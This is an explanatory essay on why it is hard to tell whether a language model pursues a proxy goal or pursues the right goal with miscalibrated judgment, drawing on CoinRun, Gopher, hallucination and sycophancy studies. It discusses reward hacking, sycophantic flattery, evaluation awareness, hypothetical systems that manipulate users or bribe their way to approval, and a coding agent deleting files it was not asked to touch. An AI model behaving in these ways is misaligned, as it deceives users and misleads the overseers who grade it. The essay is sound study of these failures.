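# Why it is hard to test whether a frontier language model pursues a proxy or pursues the right goal badly

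## How does pursuing a proxy differ from pursuing the right goal badly?

Developers want a frontier language model to pursue a particular goal, such as giving correct and useful answers. When it fails, training may have taught it to pursue a proxy, something that usually accompanied those answers, like the reader's approval. Or the model may be pursuing the right goal but misjudging how to achieve it.

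An experimenter can test whether an agent in a toy environment is pursuing a proxy or pursuing the right goal badly. If an agent in a video game has learned to run to a coin that was always at the end of the level, she can move the coin and watch where the agent runs. Experimenters can't run such a clean test on frontier language models, partly because of how developers train them.

### How developers train and grade a model

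In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this stage leads to confident errors even if every document is true. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. A model that saw the date once or never has little to go on, yet its training still pushes it to complete the sentence with something plausible. Under their theory, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

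Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main sources of the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model is then trained on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge. For mathematics and programming, developers often need neither, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against unit tests, which are small automatic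 checks that the code does its job.

A grader is whatever scores a model's answers, whether a person, a reward model, a set of unit tests or an evaluation script. Its score only approximates what the developers want. Wang and colleagues write r\*(x, y) for the true value of an answer y to a prompt x, and r̃(x, y) for the grader's score. In their account, reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers with a higher r̃ but a lower r\*, so the model scores well in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a grader that checks only the last line may give the same mark to a valid proof and to a fabricated argument that reaches the right number.

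Developers and outside researchers also grade finished models, in public benchmarks and in safety tests. A model may recognise from the form of a prompt that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This complicates the rest of the discussion, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader has a reason to behave differently when it is being graded.

### The two explanations and what each predicts

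The intended objective is what developers want the model to aim at. A proxy is a different quantity that went along with the intended objective in training, such as approval, length, or passing the tests. A model shows proxy pursuit if its behaviour follows the proxy when the two call for different behaviour. It shows miscalibration if it aims at the intended objective but estimates or weighs it wrongly.

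Miscalibration usually refers to stated probabilities. A weather forecaster is miscalibrated if it rains on only 30% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Here the term covers any faulty estimate of what would serve the objective. A model that overestimates how much detail readers want, or gives too little weight to a danger, is miscalibrated in this sense even if it never states a probability.

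In the notation above, a proxy pursuer picks the answer with the highest r̃, while a miscalibrated model picks the answer with the highest value of its own estimate of r\*. But that estimate can err toward the proxy. Suppose raters tended to prefer long answers. One model might write at length because length scored well, and another because it overestimates how much length helps a reader. On ordinary prompts, the two could produce identical text.

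The two models should behave differently when they get better information. If someone convinces the second model that this reader finds short answers more useful, its estimate becomes more accurate and its answers get shorter. The first model's answers stay the same length, because length was always its target. Better information therefore reduces errors caused by miscalibration, but not errors caused by pursuing a proxy, which continue to follow the proxy.

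*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI scheduler whose error persists even when it has the right information. The scheduler learns to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants, and it picks up the goal of booking restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls. The scheduler knows this but keeps booking tables and even persuades her to go. In another of the paper's hypotheticals, better information makes the system's behavior worse. A coding system pursues clicks on the "merge" button, which programmers use to accept a proposed change. For a long time the best way to get clicks is to write good code, but the system eventually learns enough about its own situation to find that bribery works better.

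Their experiment with a real agent is harder to interpret than the hypotheticals. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot and kept receiving negative reward, although it could observe its past reward. This looks as if the agent's goal was to follow the bot, and as if better information didn't change that goal. But the bots in training had always been right, so the agent may never have learned to treat negative reward as evidence that the bot was wrong. An error that persists despite better information is therefore evidence against miscalibration only if the system can use that information, and it can be hard to establish that a language model can.

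Shah and colleagues try to handle this with a condition on capability. They define goal misgeneralization as a system in a new situation behaving consistently with some other goal even though it has the capabilities needed for the intended one. They provisionally count a system as capable if a small amount of tuning, through a better prompt or a little extra training, would get it to do the task well. When they turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they class as a capability failure instead.

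Miscalibration is a capability failure, though a less obvious one than an agent getting stuck in a corner. A miscalibrated model can be fluent and purposeful and still wrong, which is why people mistake it for a model with a different goal. Proxy pursuit is somewhat broader than goal misgeneralization, a term Shah and colleagues reserve for cases where the training feedback was correct. If the grader itself rewarded the wrong thing, they call it specification gaming. Both count as proxy pursuit here. "Pursues" and "aims at" describe which target best fits the model's behaviour, so none of these definitions requires the model to have an inner wish.

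Even experts who know the definitions can fail to classify a real case. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had learned to be informative whether or not the answer did harm. But they leave the case open, noting that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so the raters might have preferred that answer. The answer is also consistent with a model that gave weight to harm, but too little.

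Whether a model pursues a proxy is easy to confuse with whether its errors are systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes at random, and it connects bias with the systematic pursuit of unintended goals. But a model that pursues the right goal and always puts its chance of success at 80% when it is 30% will also err in the same direction every time. A large share of bias is therefore consistent with both proxy pursuit and miscalibration, though a large share of variance is evidence against the model having any steady goal, right or wrong.

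### An example: the confident wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Post-training should have taught the model to say when it doesn't know, and they argue that such guessing persists because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If two models differ only in that one guesses whenever the other answers "I don't know", the one that guesses will score higher on such a benchmark, and developers who select models by their benchmark scores will favour it.

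The arithmetic is short. Say a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong or blank one scores 0, a guess is worth 0.3 on average and a blank is worth 0. Now let a wrong answer cost one point. The same guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a model that pursues the score and knows its odds stops guessing. A model that wrongly puts its odds at 80% expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It goes on guessing, and loses 0.4 points per question on average. In general, with a penalty of L for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

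This suggests a test in which the stated penalty for wrong answers is raised to see which models stop answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring rule with each one. The rule offered partial credit for declining, which sets the same thresholds as a penalty. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at the equivalent of penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative total means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, and the 80% model above would produce it.

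It is much less clear what the models' partial retreat shows about their aims, because a stated scoring rule is also an instruction. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same paper, declined to answer 63.2% of the questions when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Once the prompt made clear that only correct answers earned credit, it declined 1.5%, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A model pursuing a high score would behave this way, but so would one that does what the user asks, since the wording Kalai and colleagues propose for this rule includes the advice to make a best guess if unsure.

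Other experiments also fail to separate the effect of the payoff from the effect of the prompt's wording. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the prompt for some engineering problems includes a paragraph that sets a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer and tells the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. The paper acknowledges that this paragraph also draws attention to the option of declining, so any effect could come from either the payoff or the cue. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 11 frontier models prompts that set penalties of up to 100 points and tell the model to maximise the expected reward. A model that complies may be pursuing the reward or following the instruction. There is some evidence that instructions matter more. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study by Kim and Jung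 in which an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did.

Four imaginary models make the difficulty plain. Each has a true chance of 30% of being right, and each prompt states the rule.

| The model | Wrong answers cost nothing | A wrong answer costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursues the score, puts its odds at 30% | guesses | declines |
| Does what the prompt asks, puts its odds at 30% | guesses | declines |
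| Pursues the score, puts its odds at 80% | guesses | guesses |
| Aims at a useful answer, puts its odds at 80% | guesses | guesses |

The penalty sorts these models by the odds they assign but doesn't show what they aim at. To test that, an experimenter would have to change a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards without telling it what to do. Later work uses this idea to study reward-seeking, which is behaviour that depends on those beliefs.

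Even the part about odds is less certain than the table suggests, since a model may not respond to the penalty at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that a range of models kept answering almost every question as penalties rose, even when declining nearly everything would have scored best. That is hard to reconcile with Kalai and colleagues' finding that models steadily answered fewer questions as penalties rose, though the questions were different. Inflated odds alone don't seem to explain the result either. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applying a cut-off afterwards to the confidence those models stated would have improved their results, so the models could report useful information that they did not use in deciding whether to answer. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which models chose better when the task was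 split into answering, estimating confidence and then working out the expected value. Some of the error therefore comes from combining these steps, which counts as miscalibration in the wide sense even where the stated odds are decent.

One model can easily have both faults, like the score-pursuer in the table that puts its odds at 80%. There is even reason to expect both together. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in Kalai and colleagues (2025), the pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. A grader that rewards guessing could teach a model to guess for the sake of the score or to overrate its odds, and either would earn the same score in training.

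### Why it matters which fault a model has

The two faults need different fixes. If a model guesses because guessing earns points, the grader has to change. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, recommends penalising confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, and giving those admissions partial credit. Shah and colleagues suggest adding training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal disagree, but concede that nobody can foresee every situation that matters.

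If a model misjudges its odds of being right, the natural remedy is better evidence. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple procedure in which the model answers twice and judges whether its two answers agree, and the answer is withheld if they do not. With a stated penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Disagreement between its answers was evidence that GPT-5 did not know, as were the three birthdays DeepSeek gave. The gain does not explain why GPT-5 had not acted on this evidence unaided, because the procedure withheld the answers for it.

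Confusing the two problems can waste a lot of effort on the wrong repair. A new penalty does little for a model that overestimates its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule provides an incentive but can't ensure that the model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate. Better information may only make a proxy pursuer more skilful at pursuing the proxy, as with the coding system and its merge button. The diagnosis also affects research priorities. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence, and argues that people who worry about one will favour different technical work from people who worry about the other.

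The two are just as hard to tell apart outside the laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported incidents, discusses a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have misread or forgotten its instructions, or it may have been pursuing something else. The researchers told their automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, which is a sensible way to avoid false alarms but doesn't establish the cause of any particular incident. For the developer, the cause affects whether clearer instructions would help. If the agent misread the request, a clearer one should protect the files next time. If it deleted them because they stood between it and a passing test, it may do so again even though it understands the clearer request.

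## What does a conclusive test require?

The most direct way to tell the two faults apart is a decorrelation test, in which an experimenter puts the system in situations where the proxy and the intended objective require different behaviour. Researchers have run such tests in simple video games and mazes with fairly clear results, mostly because they controlled everything the agent saw in training.

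### Moving the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

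An agent that always runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so its raw success rate can make it look as if it is pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a standard agent, which got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that only moved right, sometimes jumping at random. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with a coin visible behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary training method, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. An agent that used the method to learn from the test levels got the coin 71.70% of the time, so the standard agent had room to do better.

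Shah and colleagues used a neater control in their replication, which had a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They made the coin invisible, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues also made this comparison, but their agents missed the real coin less often than an agent blind to it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

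Even in this game, more than one proxy fits the behaviour. The agent could have been heading right, or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy than the part that chose the actions, though both were trained on the same levels.

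The researchers then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. The agents went for the coin far more reliably, and randomising more levels helped further. The researchers counted runs in which an agent died or got stuck separately, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level at test. Agents of this kind can therefore learn to pursue the coin, and the original failure came from the lack of varied coin positions in training.

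Miscalibration, in which the agent aimed for the coin but had learned that coins are always on the right, doesn't explain the failure well. The stuck agent had a coin on its screen, and an agent that aimed for coins and recognised one should have turned back for it. Langosco and colleagues also found that showing the critic a coin made no discernible difference to its estimate. The agent may still have aimed for coins but been unable to recognise one in a new place, in which case it would behave just like an agent that aims to go right.

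### Scoring the goal and the proxy separately

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made the procedure more exact. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. In one of their mazes, a mouse earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top left corner. The level is non-distinguishing when the cheese is in that corner and usually distinguishing when it is elsewhere.

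They also keep two scores. The true return is what the agent earns for reaching the cheese, and the proxy return is what the same behaviour would have earned if the goal had been the corner. Training uses only the true return. Comparing the two scores distinguishes agents that would look the same on either one alone.

| The agent | True return where goal and proxy agree | True return where they disagree | Proxy return where they disagree |
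| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the goal | high | high | usually low |
| Follows the proxy | high | low | high |
| Navigates only the familiar kind of maze | high | low | low |
| Cannot navigate | low | low | low |

When agents received standard training on a fixed mix of levels and distinguishing levels were rare, their results matched the second row. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, so they could navigate. On distinguishing levels they earned a high proxy return by repeatedly reaching the corner, which a lost mouse would not do. Some of the test mazes had no solution, so the researchers also trained agents on distinguishing levels alone to see how high a true return to expect.

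Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal check that an agent is pursuing some goal. They list the possible goals R and calculate how probable the agent's path τ would be if it were pursuing one of them: p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the prior probability they assign to each goal. They then compare this with the probability of the same path under rules that have no goal. On scripted paths in a small grid, the check gave a probability of 0.9999 that the paths leading to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.0674 for random paths. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that these priors are hard to choose.

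Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the goal from the proxy, from zero to 10%, with values as low as one in 100,000. In the corner maze and a game with keys and chests, agents trained the standard way followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also say that Langosco and colleagues' 2% was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, a stronger claim than the original paper makes. Either way, no single percentage applies to every environment.

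A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to prevent an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 1%, training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average return may still produce an agent that follows the proxy on every level.

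The paper's remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In theory, an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret must also do nearly as well as possible on distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, every version of the method learned the right goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed. Most versions failed at some lower share, and one did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests game because it estimated regret badly. The method doesn't require researchers to identify the proxy in advance, but it does require distinguishing levels to train on and a reward that is reliable in them.

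In the keys-and-chests game, as in many cases with language models, the proxy is a means to the goal. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth collecting. When they reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The agents may have been pursuing keys, or they may have been pursuing chests but miscalibrated, overestimating how many keys they would need. One odd behaviour favours the first explanation. An agent would occasionally spend the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, while chests stayed shut. An agent that valued keys only for opening chests would have used them. But this behaviour also involves a kind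 of confusion, because the agent mistook a picture of a key for a key.

### A needless question from a language model

Shah and colleagues ran a similar test on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt described a computer that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, asking the user for the values of any unknown variables. It gave ten worked examples, each with two unknowns. The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or with an answer. Gopher generalised correctly to one and three unknowns. With no unknowns, it tended to ask a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied 6, it answered 8.

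The ten examples correspond to the training levels. In all of them, the rules "ask for the values you need" and "ask at least one question before answering" required the same behaviour. The rules differ when an expression has no unknowns, and in that case Gopher asked a question anyway, as the second rule requires.

Gopher could apparently tell a number from a variable, because for −1 + g it requested only the value of g. Its arithmetic was imperfect (it once gave −4 as the value of 6 + u when u was −4), but it could do sums like 6 + 2. The prompt also stated that the computer gives the value of the expression once all the variables have been given values. Gopher therefore had the relevant information and seemed able to use it in similar cases, which counts in favour of the view that it was pursuing a proxy.

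The model may also have misunderstood what the user wanted. Shah and colleagues list the intended goal as computing the expression with minimal user interaction, although the prompt contains no instruction to minimize interaction. Because all ten examples begin with a question, a model trying to please the user could infer that the user expects one, which would be miscalibration. Adding an example with no unknowns would probably stop the needless questions, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. The new example would correct a misreading of the user, but it would also give a model that copies patterns a different pattern to copy.

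The mouse in the maze receives the maze as a grid with the cheese on it, so it has little to be mistaken about. But Gopher had to infer what the user wanted from a description and ten examples, and it could misunderstand the task even if it read every word correctly.

### Five conditions

A decorrelation test can give a conclusive answer if it meets five conditions.

1. The experimenter writes down the proxy in advance. Someone who chooses it after watching the system can usually find some goal that fits. She has to write down the intended objective as well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if they had meant "line" and not "yellow".

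2. There are inputs on which the proxy and the goal disagree, and as little else as possible changes between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents found it in certain positions but not in others, so following the goal can be a matter of degree.

3. The experimenter checks the system's skill on inputs where the proxy and the goal agree. Otherwise a low score where they disagree may only mean that the system is bad at the task. The check works best when the two kinds of input are equally difficult.

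4. The experimenter knows the training distribution, including what the grader rewarded. Someone who didn't know that 2% of the CoinRun levels had a moved coin might conclude that agents learn the right goal from a fixed coin. Missing information of this kind is also why Shah and colleagues could not classify InstructGPT's advice on stealing. One of InstructGPT's developers told them privately that the rewards for answering harmful questions were probably noisy, but this was a guess.

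5. The experimenter can retrain the system on a changed distribution, to find out whether the gap in training caused the failure. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples for reward and shields as protection from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, went on favouring shields after the monsters had gone. It looked as if they wanted shields for their own sake, or had overestimated the danger. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included quiet periods, did not have this problem.

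All of these conditions are hard to meet with a frontier language model. There are many candidate proxies, and they tend to vary with correctness, so it is hard to write text that separates them from it. A model may behave differently if it recognises a skill check as a test. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained or which answers the grader rewarded. A CoinRun agent took about 30 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so Langosco and colleagues could train a new one for each mix of levels, but hardly anyone can afford to do that with a frontier model.

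## Why do correctness, approval and length move together in text?

In CoinRun, researchers could move the coin without changing the rest of the level, but it is rarely possible to change one property of a text in isolation. Making an answer longer usually also makes it better or worse, and much the same is true of making it more confident or more agreeable. In the answers that developers use for training, length, confidence and agreeableness all tend to increase with correctness, and only an expert can spot many of the exceptions.

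### What a rater can see

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers about whether it is safe to combine two medicines. She isn't a pharmacist and has only a few minutes, so she can't tell which answer is correct. She notices that one of them covers more cases, sounds confident, lists the risks neatly and agrees with what she has always heard. These are reasonable signs of correctness, because people who know a subject tend to say more about it, and more confidently, and an answer that agrees with the rater is right whenever she is.

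When a rater chooses between two answers, her choice rewards the signs of quality along with the quality itself. If the longer answer is only padded and she doesn't notice, the padding is rewarded. She may also like an answer because it agrees with her, or find a list easier to read. Length, confidence, agreement and format can raise a score both because good answers tend to have them and because raters like them for their own sake. A reward model is trained on thousands of these choices, and the data records which answer won each pair but not why.

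Wang and colleagues call these traits "survivor features" because they survive when a grader combines many criteria into one score. A language model can produce them more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training shifts the model towards them. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer, but this connection weakens as training pushes the model towards kinds of answer the grader has rarely encountered.

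### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for sycophancy, which they define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user doubted its reply and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

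To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the choices, p(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ), where φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. The weight of each feature is αᵢ, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature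 changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. However, the plain correction gave no details, while the researchers had picked the sycophantic answer as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the two differed in thoroughness and polish as well as in agreement. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, although the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The extra detail may therefore explain much of the 95% figure.

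Agreeing with a user is also the right response when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it, in three sets of human preferences. It measures how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

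The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, it was 14.5 points in the Anthropic data. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery, and suggest that the gap depends heavily on who the raters are and how they are asked.

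Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. If users in the training data are mostly right, "agree with the user" and "say what is true" earn nearly the same score, as "go right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun. The score therefore doesn't make it any easier to establish which aim the model has.

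### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2023, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, Stack uses votes from a technical question site, and RLCD uses preferences that a program generated. The table gives length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

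| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers calculated the third row by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained when answers of similar length were compared. More of it remained on Stack, perhaps because its answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

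The last row shows the result of replacing the reward model with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a fixed target. This reward contained no information about quality, but it did about as well as the reward model. The win rates compare each trained model with the one it started from, as judged by AI models in place of people.

The judges may have liked length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, it won only 48% of the time. Yet these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained on length. Training on length had apparently improved the answers in some other way. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting too far from the original model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive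 to reach the target length. If so, training a model on a proxy can also make it better at the intended objective, so improvement on that objective is poor evidence that the model pursues it.

### Correct answers that people don't approve of

Approval can also diverge from correctness when the reward is perfect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) argues that training on an imperfect reward teaches models to persuade evaluators even when the models are wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained one model that earned reward only for correct answers to questions, and another that earned it only for programs that passed every unit test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's reward did not depend on how well it explained its answers, and its explanations were generally unconvincing. They led evaluators to mark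 themselves as unsure, so a developer who judged the model by approval would have underrated it.

### Graders that exaggerate what raters like

A weak tendency among raters can become a strong one in a model trained on their judgments. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers to 100 questions, strengthening that feature and keeping the rest roughly the same. They then had people, reward models and AI judges choose the better version.

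The models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. (The paper calls this disagreement "miscalibration", a different sense from the one used here.) On average, the strength of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. For example, when only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, raters chose it only 54.4% of the time. The reward models trained on this data preferred jargon so often that they disagreed with people in more than half of the test comparisons.

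For lists, by contrast, the reward models' preference mostly matched people's. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of comparisons. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but the AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, against roughly 50% for people. The human figures are rough because they come from 100 pairs per feature, with three raters for each pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people may have noticed a feature more easily when it was the main difference between two answers. Even so, developers who replace human raters with an AI judge may reward flattery more than people would.

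### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a reasonable basis for a reward because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

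The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. Scores on OpenAI's own evaluation sets generally looked good, and so did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between answers and patterns of use. They measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so they were unlikely to reveal a model that gained approval at the expense of honesty. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

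This case doesn't settle what the model was aiming at. The updated model may have learned to seek approval, which would be proxy pursuit, or it may have learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that reassurance helps people, which would be miscalibration. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That explains how the developers chose the reward, but it fits either account of the model. The success of the rollback also fits both, since going back to an earlier version would remove either fault.

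### Why statistics can't easily separate them

A researcher who can't vary quality and length independently in the text may try to separate their effects in the analysis, as Sharma and colleagues did with their 23 features. Suppose she has many pairs of answers and knows how strongly a model favours one answer in each pair. Let G be the difference in quality and P the difference in length, both scaled to variance 1, with correlation r. She fits the model's preference as aG + bP. Then b should be zero if the preference depends only on quality, and a should be zero if it depends only on length.

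When G and P are highly correlated, most pairs are uninformative because the better answer is also the longer one. Only the part of P that G doesn't predict helps her estimate b, and that part has a variance of 1 − r². To estimate b as precisely as she could with uncorrelated variables, she needs 1/(1 − r²) times as much data, which is about 5 times as much at r = 0.9 and 50 times at r = 0.99. Sharma and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. Two of their features were agreement with beliefs the user had stated and with beliefs the user had only implied. Their estimates of the two weights were correlated, so they reported only the combined effect.

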